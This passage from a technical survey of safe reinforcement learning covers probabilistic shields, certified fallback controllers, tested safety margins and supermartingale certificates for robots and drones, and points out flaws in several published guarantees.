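Suppose the robot is in the left corridor and its policy drives on. Whether the policy is acceptable depends on what it would have done in the right corridor, but the shield can use only the current run. Blocking the move interferes with the acceptable policy that drives on only in the left corridor. If the shield allows the move, it must block driving on in the right corridor, which interferes with the acceptable policy that drives on only there. Heck and colleagues prove that the same conflict can arise for every limit strictly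 between 0 and 1. At a limit of 0, the ordinary safety shield is both safe and as permissive as possible.

They describe two simple shields that each give up part of the ideal. The *optimistic* shield assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible on all the runs that did not happen. It adds up the extra risk of the choices so far:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big[\,Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\,\big].$$

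Here $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the history up to step $k$, $V_{\min}(s_k)$ is the lowest achievable risk from state $s_k$, and $Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)$ is the lowest achievable risk after the choice $d_k$, which can be random. The shield allows a choice if the sum does not exceed $\varepsilon - V_{\min}(s_0)$.

For the drone, this budget is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. The first short cut uses 0.09 of it. The second would add $0.9 \cdot 0.09 = 0.081$, for a total of 0.171, so the shield blocks it. The shield fails in the corridors. Driving on uses exactly 0.5 in either one, so the shield allows it in both, and a policy that always drives on still always collides.

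The *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst case for the other runs. It allows a risky choice only after the policy has made enough safe choices on the current run to offset this assumption. It always enforces the limit, but it blocks the drone's first short cut, even for a policy that would never take the second. It also blocks driving on in both corridors. In experiments, it allowed the same actions as an ordinary safety shield, which blocks every avoidable risk.

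### Building a shield from what the learner tries

A less cautious design chooses in advance which risks to allow. In the corridor example, it can allow driving on in the left corridor and forbid it in the right, or the reverse. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield *saturated* if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. Saturated shields always exist, but a model can have many, and none allows everything that another does.

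They construct such a shield step by step from a log of the learner's choices. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. For each choice in the log, the algorithm computes the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed that choice after that history. If this risk is within the limit, the algorithm adds the choice. A useless risk early in the log can use up the allowance for a valuable one later, so the resulting shield can exclude the best acceptable policy.

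The shield can also allow more choices during learning. It blocks a new risky choice the first time and, if the choice fits the budget, allows it from the next episode onwards. Updating in the middle of an episode would be unsafe because the policy could then drive on in both corridors. The shield would allow driving on in the left corridor during a run that goes left, and in the right corridor during a run that goes right.

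The table shows results under a limit of 0.2 for an agent that pursued reward without regard for safety. Each cell gives the share of its choices that the shield allowed, followed by the probability of reaching a bad state.

| Model | Ordinary safety shield | Additive δ-shield | Built during learning | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor with a pit, 15 states | 2%, 0 | 74%, 0.125 | 94%, 0.125 | 97%, 0.125 |
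| power management, 797 states | 77%, 0 | 100%, 0.479 | 87%, 0.062 | 91%, 0.097 |
| drone delivery, 1,859 states | 21%, 0 | 100%, 0.240 | 54%, 0.160 | 66%, 0.200 |
| larger drone delivery, 87,000 states | 16%, 0 | 92%, 0.139 | 73%, 0.197 | 74%, 0.200 |

The δ-shield exceeded the limit in two of the four models. In the largest model, it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the new shields, but nothing guaranteed this in advance.

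The new shields need more computation and memory than the ordinary shield. The one built during learning handled 700 to 1,800 choices per second on a single processor core, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the ordinary shield, and used up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory. In most cases, the shields built from logs came close to their final permissiveness within 40,000 construction steps. Versions that kept no memory of earlier steps were often much more restrictive. All of these shields require the exact transition probabilities.

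### Carrying the budget in the state

The conflict in the corridors arises because the shield has no information about what the policy would do on other runs. It can be avoided by making the learner commit to a division of risk before the coin toss. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduce ProbShield, which adds information about risk to the state and restricts the learner's actions accordingly. The learner divides its remaining risk among the possible next states. In the corridors, the average risk must not exceed 0.5, so the learner could assign a risk of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or 0.5 to each.

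Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2* (2026), extend this method to rules that contain one probability requirement inside another. Their main example is

$$P_{\ge q}\big(\Box\; P_{\ge 0.6}(\Box\,\neg\mathit{unsafe})\big).$$

This requires that, with probability at least $q$, the system always remains in states from which its chance of staying safe forever is at least 60%. The designers intend it for a system that should hand over to a human when that chance falls below 60%. The rule is stricter than "stay safe with probability at least $q$". If a run passes through a state with a 50% chance of disaster and survives, it satisfies the plain safety rule but violates this one.

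For each probability requirement in the formula, the state carries a number, which acts as a promise about the rest of the run. At each step the learner chooses a distribution over actions and a new promise for every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if two conditions hold:

1. The average of the new promises, weighted by the transition probabilities, is at least the current promise.
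2. Some policy can keep each new promise from the state it belongs to.

Instead of the full history, the algorithm tracks a single number, the promise, which is the minimum probability of avoiding a crash from the current point onward. It computes which promises are achievable before learning starts. In the drone example, the initial promise is 0.8. The first short cut causes a crash with probability 0.1, so if the drone takes it and survives, the promise must rise to at least $0.8/0.9 \approx 0.889$. The second short cut would then give only a 0.81 chance of avoiding a crash, which is too low, while the safe route gives 0.9. If the drone starts with the safe route instead, the promise can stay at 0.8, and the second short cut becomes acceptable.

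The shielded learner satisfies the rule throughout training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy in the enlarged model is also the best of all policies that satisfy the rule, but this doesn't guarantee that a learner will find it. The learner must now choose continuous quantities as well as actions, and the experiments use a neural network trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that may converge to a worse policy. If the network outputs an unacceptable choice, the shield mixes it with a known acceptable one until the mixture is acceptable.

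The method needs the transition probabilities, at least for the part of the system that affects safety. In a Pacman game, leaving out the coins made the computation practical, although more than 100,000 states remained.

### When the system learns its own backup policy

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use a simpler decision rule that resembles handing control back to the initial controller. At step $t$, the shield asks how likely a violation would be if the system took the learner's proposed action and then followed a backup policy forever. If the answer is below a step limit $\varepsilon_t$, the learner acts. Otherwise the backup policy does. The step limits add up to at most $\varepsilon$, for example through

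$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{6\,\varepsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}.$$

Their first theorem states that the whole run then violates the specification with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The proof leaves out the risk that the backup policy takes before the learner's first accepted action. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1% and the first step has an unavoidable risk of 0.9%. The first step limit is 0.61%, so the backup policy acts and takes the 0.9% risk. The later step limits add up to another 0.39%, so the total can reach almost 1.3%. In general the total can approach $2\varepsilon$. A designer can repair the guarantee by requiring that the step limits and the backup policy's risk from the start add up to at most $\varepsilon$.

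The rule can also be too cautious. If the designer divides the drone's 20% limit evenly over its three steps, each step has a limit of 6.7%. That is less than the risk of the landing alone, so the learner never gets to act. For practical use, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest subtracting only the immediate risk of each step from the remaining budget.

RECREG learns its backup policy alongside the main one, so what it guarantees early in training depends on what it knows at the start:

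- If it knows the transition probabilities, it can compute the backup policy in advance. With the repair above, the guarantee then holds from the first step.
- If it estimates the probabilities from experience, the guarantee begins only after enough visits to every state-action pair.
- If it learns the risks directly, without a model, the guarantee holds only in the limit.

The number of visits in the second case grows as $(H/\varepsilon')^2\,|S|\log(|A||S|/\delta)$. $H$ is the number of steps within which the danger of an action becomes apparent, $\varepsilon'$ is a tolerance smaller than the step limit, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the chance of a wrong estimate. With 100 states, 4 actions, $H = 10$, $\varepsilon' = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about a hundred billion visits per pair, up to a constant factor. Some of these pairs are dangerous,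 so the learner would have to take the actions that the shield is meant to block.

*ProSh* (2025) has the same weakness. Its shield is model-free, with a guarantee that depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of risk, and the paper leaves safety early in training to future work. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes more prior knowledge, namely which transitions are possible, and estimates only their probabilities.

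An engineer with a proven initial controller can use it as the backup, since RECREG's argument does not require the best possible backup policy. The shield still has to predict the risk of the learner's action.

In tests on small models, RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all cases, and the exceptions were mostly in the larger models. In a separate comparison on four tasks with known probabilities, it earned more reward than ProbShield on all four. On a grid with bombs, for instance, it averaged 26.3 against ProbShield's 19.0. ProbShield can in principle represent the best policy within the overall limit, but Goodall and Belardinelli found that its larger set of choices made learning harder.

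### Improving a policy one action at a time

Ding and colleagues improved a correct policy in steps, each of which kept the probability of satisfying the specification at one. The closest counterpart for specifications that must hold with a stated probability comes from work on ethical and social norms. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) consider agents, such as home care robots, that have a mission and obligations that limit how they carry it out. (Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission.) An obligation might be to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard, with probability at least $\lambda$.

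Their algorithm takes a known MDP and a policy that meets the obligation, with one fixed action per state. It then visits the states in turn:

1. Compute the probability $x_s$ that the current policy meets the goal from each state $s$.
2. For each action $a$ in the current state, compute $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x_{s'}$, the probability of success after taking $a$ once and then following the current policy.
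3. Keep only the actions for which this probability is at least $\lambda$.
4. Switch to the one with the highest expected reward, if it improves on the current action.

Makarova and Abbas state that every intermediate policy meets the obligation. The drone flight is a counterexample. Suppose each short cut earns 1, nothing else earns anything, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The algorithm starts with the two safe routes. In the first stage, the short cut leaves a success probability of 0.81, so the algorithm accepts it. In the second stage, the other short cut also leaves 0.81, measured from that point, so the algorithm accepts it too. The success probability from the start is now 0.729. On the next pass, the algorithm rejects the first short cut as a candidate but keeps it anyway, because the safe route earns less.

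The error is in the third step, which compares $\lambda$ with the probability of satisfying the specification from the current state instead of from the start. An easy fix is to recompute the probability from the start for each proposed change and reject the change if that probability is below $\lambda$. Every policy in the sequence then satisfies the specification with probability at least $\lambda$.

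Even with this repair, the algorithm can stop at a policy that no single change improves, although a better policy exists. Suppose the second short cut earns 2 instead of 1. The algorithm tries the first stage first and takes its short cut, which uses up the budget. To reach the better flight, it would have to drop the first short cut before taking the second, but it never accepts a change that lowers the reward.

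Makarova and Abbas acknowledge this limitation, and their theorem guarantees only a local optimum. On a model with four states, the algorithm raised the policy's value from 69.98 to 71.05, the best possible value. On a model with six states, it got stuck at a policy that was not the best. Occasionally choosing a random action helped it escape, and for one specification this worked best with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4.

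### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

A guarantee "with probability 0.99" can refer to the behaviour of the controller, to the reliability of the verification, or to the reward.

| Probability that | What is random |
|---|---|
| a run violates the specification | the events during the run |
| the verification is mistaken | the data behind the estimated model |
| the new policy earns less than the old one | the data used to choose the new policy |

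Suppose a hundred drones use the same controller for one flight each. If each flight has a 1% risk of a crash, one drone crashes on average. If there is instead a 1% chance that the verification was wrong, the proven limit usually holds for the whole fleet, but for about one design in a hundred it may hold for none of the drones.

RECREG's guarantee for estimated models involves both the probability that the procedure errs and the probability of a violation when it doesn't. If the first is 5% and the second is at most 1%, the overall risk of a violation can be as high as $0.05 + 0.95 \cdot 0.01$, or about 6%.

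The probability of a loss in reward belongs to *safe policy improvement*, where "safe" usually has nothing to do with a specification. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, define the goal as

$$\Pr\big(V^{\mathrm{new}} \ge V^{\mathrm{old}} - \zeta\big) > 1-\delta,$$

where $V$ is the expected discounted reward, $\zeta$ is an allowed loss and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. The learner has the old policy and a record of its past behaviour but cannot try anything new.

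A common method, *SPIBB*, changes the old policy only where there is enough data. Suppose the old policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data contain 500, 300 and 20 examples of these actions. If the method requires at least 200 examples to change an action's probability, the third action keeps its probability of 0.2. The remaining 0.8 goes to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value.

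Engelen and colleagues reduce the data needed by pooling examples that share an unknown probability. Both icy cells on the floor have the same chance of a slide, for instance, so data from one also apply to the other. Engelen and colleagues also remove actions whose best possible outcome is worse than what another action guarantees. In some tests, each technique reduced the data needed by about two orders of magnitude. Pooling made occasional losses more severe, because one bad estimate affected many states.

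The formal guarantee can be very loose. In a taxi simulation with $\delta = 0.05$, the allowed loss was about 2,895. In a game of rock-paper-scissors, the allowed loss fell from 41 to 19 when the minimum number of examples rose from 200 to 1,000. Engelen and colleagues observed no losses above these limits.

In each state, the new policy that SPIBB produces takes only actions that the old policy already takes there. If the old policy is a randomised controller that satisfies a safety rule with probability one, and the states record everything the rule depends on, the new policy satisfies the rule too.

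This protection doesn't extend to liveness rules. A robot at the bench that works with probability 0.98 and checks with probability 0.02 visits C infinitely often. With enough data, SPIBB moves all the probability to working, which earns more, and the robot never visits C again. The protection doesn't extend to risk limits either, because a policy that crosses the ice on one trip in ten can become one that always crosses.

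## Continuous systems: improving a verified controller within a tested margin

The robot at the bench has only two states, but a drone has infinitely many, because its position, velocity and orientation can each take any value in a range. Its possible actions are also infinite, because the thrust it applies can take any value in a range too. The algorithm that finds safe actions by removing states one at a time can't go through all these states, and a table can't list all the allowed actions.

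An engineer can divide each variable's range into intervals and treat each combination of intervals as one state, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with 100 intervals each give $10^{20}$ states. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes finite models whose error has a known bound, so that a proof about the finite model also covers the continuous system. Current algorithms either take a long time to find a small model of this kind or quickly produce a very large one.

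A less ambitious approach is to verify a single controller and let a learner deviate from it a little.

### Testing a controller with a margin

Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, take this approach. They need a safe controller and a simulator, but they don't need to know how either works inside. Their method has three steps:

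1. Add a random disturbance from a small set $E$ to each of the controller's commands, and test whether the system still satisfies the specification.
2. Train a learner that chooses corrections from $E$ to earn more reward.
3. Test the learned controller.

For a wheeled robot, $E$ might contain changes of up to 0.002 m/s in speed and 0.01 rad/s in turning rate. If the safe controller commands 0.1 m/s, the learner can choose any speed from 0.098 to 0.102 m/s.

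The algorithm starts with a small $E$ and enlarges it after every successful test, because a larger set gives the learner more freedom. It keeps the last set that passed.

#### Rules about signals

The specifications are in *signal temporal logic* (STL), which adapts temporal logic to real-valued signals in continuous time. Its basic statements are inequalities, and its operators can carry time limits. For example, $\Box_{[0,2]}\,(|s| \le 2)$ means "for the next two seconds, $s$ stays between −2 and 2."

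Each run also has a *robustness*, a number that is zero or more exactly when the run satisfies the formula. It shows whether the run broke the rule and, if not, how close it came. For this formula, robustness can be the smallest value of $2 - |s(t)|$ during the two seconds. A signal whose magnitude peaks at 1.7 has a robustness of 0.3, and one whose magnitude peaks at 2.4 has −0.4.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) uses STL to require a simulated F-16 to keep its airspeed within a band during the last seconds of each manoeuvre. A shield filters the learner's throttle commands using conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives error margins from past prediction errors. The aircraft kept to the rule and performed almost as well as without the shield.

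#### What a series of passing runs proves

Suppose that more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all runs would break the specification. The chance that $N$ independent runs all satisfy it is then less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. So if $N$ runs all pass, an engineer can conclude that at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of runs satisfy the specification, with a confidence of at least

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N .$$

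For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $N = 459$, this is just over 0.99. The table gives some other cases.

| Passing runs | Share of runs that satisfy the rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | at least 95% | 92.3% |
| 459 | at least 99% | 99% |
| 4,603 | at least 99.9% | 99% |
| about 4.6 million | at least 99.9999% | 99% |

The share describes the controller's behaviour, and the confidence allows for the chance that the test runs were unrepresentative. Krasowski and colleagues state the result as a bound on robustness. With the same confidence, at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of runs have a robustness no lower than the lowest in the test.

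The formula does not include the number of state variables, so a robot with a hundred joints needs no more test runs than one with two wheels, but no number of runs gives a probability of one. The test draws its starting states uniformly at random, so the guarantee is an average over starting states. If 1% of runs fail, they may all start in the same corner of the room, and a robot that always starts there might fail every time.

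Repeating the test with larger and larger sets doesn't reduce the confidence in the final $E$. The algorithm stops at the first failure, so it can return an unacceptable set only if the first unacceptable set it tries passes its test. The chance of that is below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$.

#### Why the learned controller needs its own test

The first test uses random disturbances, but a learner chooses its corrections for a purpose, so they may all push in the same direction. Suppose a car's controller keeps the car parallel to the road without steering it back to the middle of the lane, and each correction can move the car up to 1 cm sideways. Over 300 steps, random corrections mostly cancel out, typically leaving the car about 10 cm to one side of its original path. A learner that moves the car the full 1 cm to the left every time shifts it 3 metres. With 60 cm of room on each side, the controller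 would pass practically every random test, but this learner would take the car out of the lane after 60 steps.

Krasowski and colleagues expect the first result to carry over in most cases, but they retest the learned controller in case it doesn't. The retest doesn't cover the controllers that the learner tries during training. That is harmless in a simulator, but a real car could leave the lane before the retest. A proof that the safe controller tolerates every sequence of disturbances from $E$ would also cover training and make the retest unnecessary.

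A designer who retrains and retests a controller after a failed test should also use more runs in each test. If a bad controller has a 1% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of ten bad controllers passes is almost 10%.

#### The evasion task

In the experiment, a robot had to reach a goal while another object moved across its path. Whenever the object was ahead and a simple forecast showed the two coming within 0.4 metres of each other in the next second, the robot had to turn in a prescribed direction until it was at right angles to its direct route, and then drive on. Krasowski and colleagues required a specific manoeuvre, rather than only forbidding collisions, because ships, for example, have to evade in ways that others can predict.

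A run scored −1 if the robot broke the rule. Otherwise, its score was the fraction of the distance to the goal that the robot had covered plus the fraction of the allowed time remaining. The score therefore served as both the robustness measure and a performance measure.

The safe controller passed 50 runs with random disturbances, and its lowest score was 0.276. The learner trained for a million steps, with a reward for getting closer to the goal than the safe controller would have. It overtook the safe controller after about 50,000 steps and eventually chose corrections mostly near the edge of $E$. The learned controller also passed its 50 runs, with a lowest score of 0.221. Krasowski and colleagues then ran it on physical robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely.

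The learned controller scored only slightly higher than the safe one, averaging 0.78 against 0.76 over 200 runs. If the runs were independent, this difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.03. The margin left little room for improvement, since a speed change of 0.002 m/s moves a robot only 2 cm in ten seconds. Fifty runs are also a weak test, because a controller that breaks the rule in 1% of its runs would pass 61% of the time.

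### A certified fallback instead of a fixed margin

The set $E$ is the same in every state, so it must be small enough for the most dangerous state. A robot in the middle of an empty hall must therefore keep its actions as close to the safe controller's as a robot beside a wall. Handing control back to a fallback controller only when necessary gives the learner more freedom where there is more room.

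For continuous systems, the fallback usually has a small *invariant set*, a region that the system provably never leaves while the fallback is in control. An engineer can often find one around an equilibrium, such as a drone hovering in place, where a simple linear controller works. The learner may take the system far outside this region as long as the fallback can bring it back safely.

#### When the dynamics have to be learned

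*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* addresses systems whose dynamics are not known exactly. The engineer supplies a linear fallback controller and its invariant set, and the method learns a *Gaussian process* model of the dynamics. This model predicts the next state and an uncertainty range, which is wide where the model has little data.

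Like Bastani's monitor, the shield simulates the learner's action followed by the fallback, but it predicts an ellipsoid of likely states at each step instead of a single state. It allows the action if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region and the last one lies inside the invariant set.

At each step $t$, the prediction is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. If these limits add up to $\varepsilon$ and the system starts in the invariant set, the theorem guarantees that the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. It assumes smooth dynamics, bounded disturbances and predictions that are close to normally distributed. It also assumes that the model's uncertainty ranges are accurate, which holds only with probability $1-\delta$.

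The published formula makes the ellipsoids too small for this theorem because it takes their radius from the normal distribution of a single variable. For a probability limit of 0.00001, it gives a radius of 4.3 standard deviations. In a system with four state variables, that ellipsoid misses the next state with probability 0.0011, about a hundred times the limit. The proof doesn't cover a miss, though a miss doesn't always lead to a violation. The correct radius for one prediction is 5.3 standard deviations, and it must be larger when the shield checks many steps at once.

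In tests on ten simulated tasks, the shielded system had no safety violations at the end of training. On seven tasks, it earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed safe. Early in training, however, some runs broke the safety rule because the model's uncertainty ranges were not yet accurate. The method therefore guarantees safety from the first step only if the engineer already has enough data for an accurate model.

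The quality of the fallback also matters. A simulated hopping robot with 11 observed variables stayed upright and collected the full reward for doing so, but the shield replaced the learner's action at every step.

#### When the dynamics are known

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train the fallback too, which enlarges the region from which it can recover. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic and known exactly. A neural network steers the system towards a small certified region $B$, and a linear controller keeps it inside $B$ once it arrives.

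The network's training reward is $\beta^n$ if it steers the system safely into $B$ in $n$ steps, for some $\beta$ below 1, and 0 if it fails. This teaches it to recover quickly and from as many states as possible. Nobody has to verify the network, because the dynamics are known and a computer can simulate the whole recovery from the current state. If the network fails to recover from a state in simulation, that state doesn't count as recoverable.

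Yun and colleagues then train a second network for the actual task. Instead of switching to the fallback when this network proposes an unsafe command, they adjust the command as little as possible:

$$u = \arg\min_{v \in K(x)} \lVert v - \pi(x) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the proposed command in state $x$, and $K(x)$ is the set of commands that keep a safe recovery available. To find $K(x)$, the algorithm simulates the recovery and computes how each command would change the distances to the safety limits along the simulated path. The smaller a distance is, the more slowly a command may reduce it. The fallback's command always meets these conditions, so $K(x)$ is never empty.

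If every starting state is recoverable, the theorem guarantees that the system stays safe forever, whatever the task network proposes, so safety holds from the first training step. In practice, the algorithm checks the simulated recovery only at selected moments and updates the command at fixed intervals, so the guarantee also requires smooth dynamics and frequent enough updates. The learned controller can be the best one that this fallback can certify, but there may be a better safe controller that the fallback cannot certify.

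In both main experiments, the ideal path left the safe region. A vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre while following a path that swung 2.5 metres to each side. A simulated quadrotor with ten state variables had to fly a loop whose top was half a metre above the ceiling. The table shows the typical distance from the ideal path and the share of 10,000 test episodes without a violation.

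| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, learned fallback | 0.53 m, 100% safe | 0.59 m, 100% safe |
| Yun and colleagues, hand-designed fallback | 0.97 m, 100% safe | 1.34 m, 100% safe |
| Bastani's model predictive shielding | 0.68 m, 97.8% safe | 1.99 m, 100% safe |
| high penalty for violations, no shield | 1.11 m, 100% safe | 1.14 m, 99.9% safe |
| low penalty for violations, no shield | 0.53 m, 1.8% safe | 1.00 m, 47.3% safe |

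The learned fallback had roughly half the error of the hand-designed one. For the vehicle, no controller that stays in the lane can have an error below about 0.35 metres over a full swing, so 0.53 metres is fairly close to the limit. The quadrotor's learned fallback recovered from 84% of the states that mattered for the task, and the hand-designed one from 60%. The difference was largest near the ceiling, where the rates were 69% and 36%.

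Yun and colleagues also tried adding the safety layer only after training the quadrotor's network. The layer still prevented every violation, but tracking was 41 to 45% worse than when the network trained with it. Training the task network took almost 13 hours on one graphics processor, and each decision afterwards took 0.62 milliseconds. The computation needed to simulate a recovery grows with about the cube of the number of state variables, whereas the size of a grid grows exponentially.

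### Functions that prove a temporal property

A fallback with an invariant set proves that the system avoids certain states. For a rule such as "visit C infinitely often", engineers can use a *supermartingale certificate*, a function that assigns a number $F(s) \ge 0$ to each state $s$. If the expected value of $F$ falls by at least a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ at every step outside C, the system reaches C with probability one, because $F$ can't fall below zero. The expected number of steps to reach C from state $s$ is at most $F(s)/\varepsilon$. $F$ may jump back up at C, but the same argument then applies to the next visit, so the system visits C infinitely often with probability one.

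For "always check" at the bench, $F(W) = 2$ and $F(C) = 0$ is a valid certificate. A check leads to W or C with probability 1/2 each, so the expected value of $F$ falls from 2 to 1. "Always work" has no certificate, because the robot stays at W and $F$ stays the same.

In this small example, the improved controller, "10 work steps, then one check", also has a certificate if the state includes the robot's counter. Let $F$ be the expected number of steps until the next visit to C. It is 22 at the start of a working period and falls by 1 with each work step, to 12 just before the check. After the check, it is 0 if the door was open and 22 if it was shut, so on average it is 11, again a decrease of 1.

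#### Certificates for any LTL rule

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, use certificates that cover every LTL specification. An automaton turns the specification into one or more Streett conditions of the form "if the run visits $A$ infinitely often, it also visits $B$ infinitely often". For each condition, the engineer needs a function with these properties:

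- In states that belong to $A$ but not $B$, the expected value of $F$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$.
- In states that belong to neither, the expected value doesn't rise.
- In states that belong to $B$, $F$ may change in any way.

These properties must hold throughout a region that contains the starting states and that the controller never leaves. For "visit C infinitely often", $A$ contains every state and $B$ contains only C. For "eventually, always docked", $A$ contains the states away from the dock and $B$ is empty. The function then falls at every step away from the dock and never rises on average, so the robot can spend only finitely many steps away.

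The state space can be infinite. In one of the paper's examples, a number $x$ starts at 100. At each step, the controller halves it and random noise adds or subtracts up to 0.1. The specification requires $x$ to eventually stay between −1 and 1, and not to fall below −1 before then. After seven halvings, 100 becomes 0.78, and the accumulated noise is less than 0.2, so $x$ must be below 1. A single function proves that the specification holds for the infinitely many values $x$ can take along the way.

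#### Value functions as certificates

The hard part is finding the function. Abate and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning already computes something suitable. Suppose a controller reaches C from every state within some bounded expected time. Give it a reward of 1 for each step at C and 0 elsewhere, and let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted reward from state $s$. Then

$$F(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V(s)$$

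is a certificate. Each step outside C brings the next reward closer, so $V$ rises on average and $F$ falls. For "always check" with $\gamma = 0.9$, $F$ is 6.90 at W and 6.21 at C. From W, its expected value after one step is 6.55, which is a fall of 0.35.

The reward in this construction comes from the specification. A learner whose ordinary reward comes from performing its task would need a second value function for the certificate.

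More general Streett conditions need a different reward. One version also rewards states from which the controller will never again visit $A$ or $B$, but the engineer may not be able to identify these states. Another rewards $B$, penalises the rest of $A$ and applies the discount only in states in $A$ or $B$. The engineer can define this version from the specification alone, but this kind of discounting is less common in reinforcement learning.

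The construction doesn't work for every correct controller. Suppose a robot works at the bench for periods that grow without limit. It still visits C infinitely often with probability one, and the expected number of steps until the next visit is a valid certificate. But the value function $F$ is not a valid certificate, because it can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ and so can't fall by a fixed amount at each step of ever longer periods. This controller attains the best mean payoff, so a designer who wants this kind of proof has to accept slightly less reward, for instance by limiting the robot to 100 steps of work before each check.

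Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a 20-by-20 grid with slippery movement and eight specifications. For each specification, they compared a controller that satisfied it with probability one and one that didn't. The certificates passed the check for all eight correct controllers and failed it for the others, matching the results of a standard model checker. The model checker alone would have been enough on a finite grid, so the practical benefit would come in continuous systems, which they leave to future work.

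#### Checking a certificate in a continuous system

In a continuous system, both the controller and the certificate are usually neural networks, and a computer can't check the expected fall of $F$ at every point. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) checks it on a grid and uses a bound on how steeply the networks' outputs can change to cover the points in between. If the check fails at a point, the method either refines the grid there or uses the point as a training example for both networks.

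The specification is to reach a target without first entering an unsafe region, with probability at least $\rho$. The certificate must be at most 1 in the starting states and at least $1/(1-\rho)$ in the unsafe ones, and it must fall on average at every step before the system reaches the target. A non-negative quantity that falls on average has at most a 1% chance of rising from 1 to 100, so a certificate that is at least 100 throughout the unsafe region proves a success probability of at least 99%.

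To prove a probability of 99.9999%, the certificate must rise to one million, and a function that steep requires an extremely fine grid. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the certificate's logarithm, which only has to rise to 13.8. On four systems with two state variables, they proved 99.9999% in under three minutes on average. With three variables, they proved 99.9999% for one system and 99.99% for the other. With four variables, they reached 99.99% within 90 minutes in only half of their attempts.

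The method starts from a controller trained by an ordinary learning algorithm, without any guarantee, and changes it until the proof succeeds. These changes do not take the reward into account, so a designer who wants to keep the reward high would have to add it to the training objective.

#### Whether an improved controller can carry its own proof

In principle, a designer could train a better controller, estimate its value function for the specification and check whether that estimate is a valid certificate. If it passes, the new controller replaces the old one; otherwise, the old one stays in use. The certificate's validity doesn't depend on how the designer found it, so errors in learning can't lead to a false proof.

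However, errors can make the check fail for a correct controller. If reaching C takes up to 100 steps on average and $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem guarantees a fall of at least 0.0037 per step. Errors of 0.002 in each of the estimated values of two neighbouring states can hide a fall of that size. A failed check also doesn't show whether the controller or the estimate is at fault. Abate and colleagues know of no method that learns certificates from data for general LTL rules, although methods exist for simpler rules, such as reaching a target safely.

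### Which methods reach probability one, and which handle liveness

| Method | Guarantee for the final controller | Liveness | Guarantee during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| tested margin (Krasowski and colleagues) | a stated share of runs, with stated confidence | only with a deadline | none |
| shield with a Gaussian-process model | probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, if the model is accurate | no | only once the model is accurate |
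| learned fallback (Yun and colleagues) | every run, if the dynamics are exact | no | the same as for the final controller |
| logarithmic certificates (Badings and colleagues) | probability up to 99.9999% in tests | reaching a target | none |
| value functions as certificates (Abate and colleagues) | probability one | any LTL rule | only for controllers that pass the check |

Because every test run ends, tests can't show that a controller will keep returning to the charger forever, but they can show, though only with high probability, that it returns within ten minutes.

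The method of Yun and colleagues could handle some liveness rules if the fallback controller were also run regularly, because the fallback always reaches the region $B$ within a fixed time. For example, if $B$ surrounds a hover point above a drone's charger, the drone would return there again and again on every run.

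## When the model is estimated or wrong

Every guarantee so far is about a model. It applies to the real system only if the model is right in the respects the proof depends on.

### Wrong probabilities and missing transitions

Whether a controller with finite memory satisfies the specification almost surely depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability. If the model identifies those transitions correctly, errors in their probabilities cannot invalidate the guarantee, but they can make visits to C much rarer. If the door at the bench is really open one time in a thousand, a robot that works ten steps between checks visits C every 11,001 steps on average instead of every 23.

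Now suppose the engineer is right about the door but has overlooked an open stairwell beside it. On one check in a thousand, the robot falls in and cannot get out. A robot that keeps checking eventually falls in with probability one, and a robot that stops checking never visits C again. Under the model, the probability of satisfying the specification is one, but in reality it is zero for every controller.

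A model can also contain a transition that doesn't exist in reality. For a safety rule, this error can reduce reward but not safety, since a robot that avoids an imaginary hole is still safe. Sure satisfaction also still holds, because it covers every run of the model, including all the real ones. Almost-sure satisfaction can fail, because it may depend on an outcome that is possible only in the model. For example, if the door is permanently locked, "always check" never reaches C.

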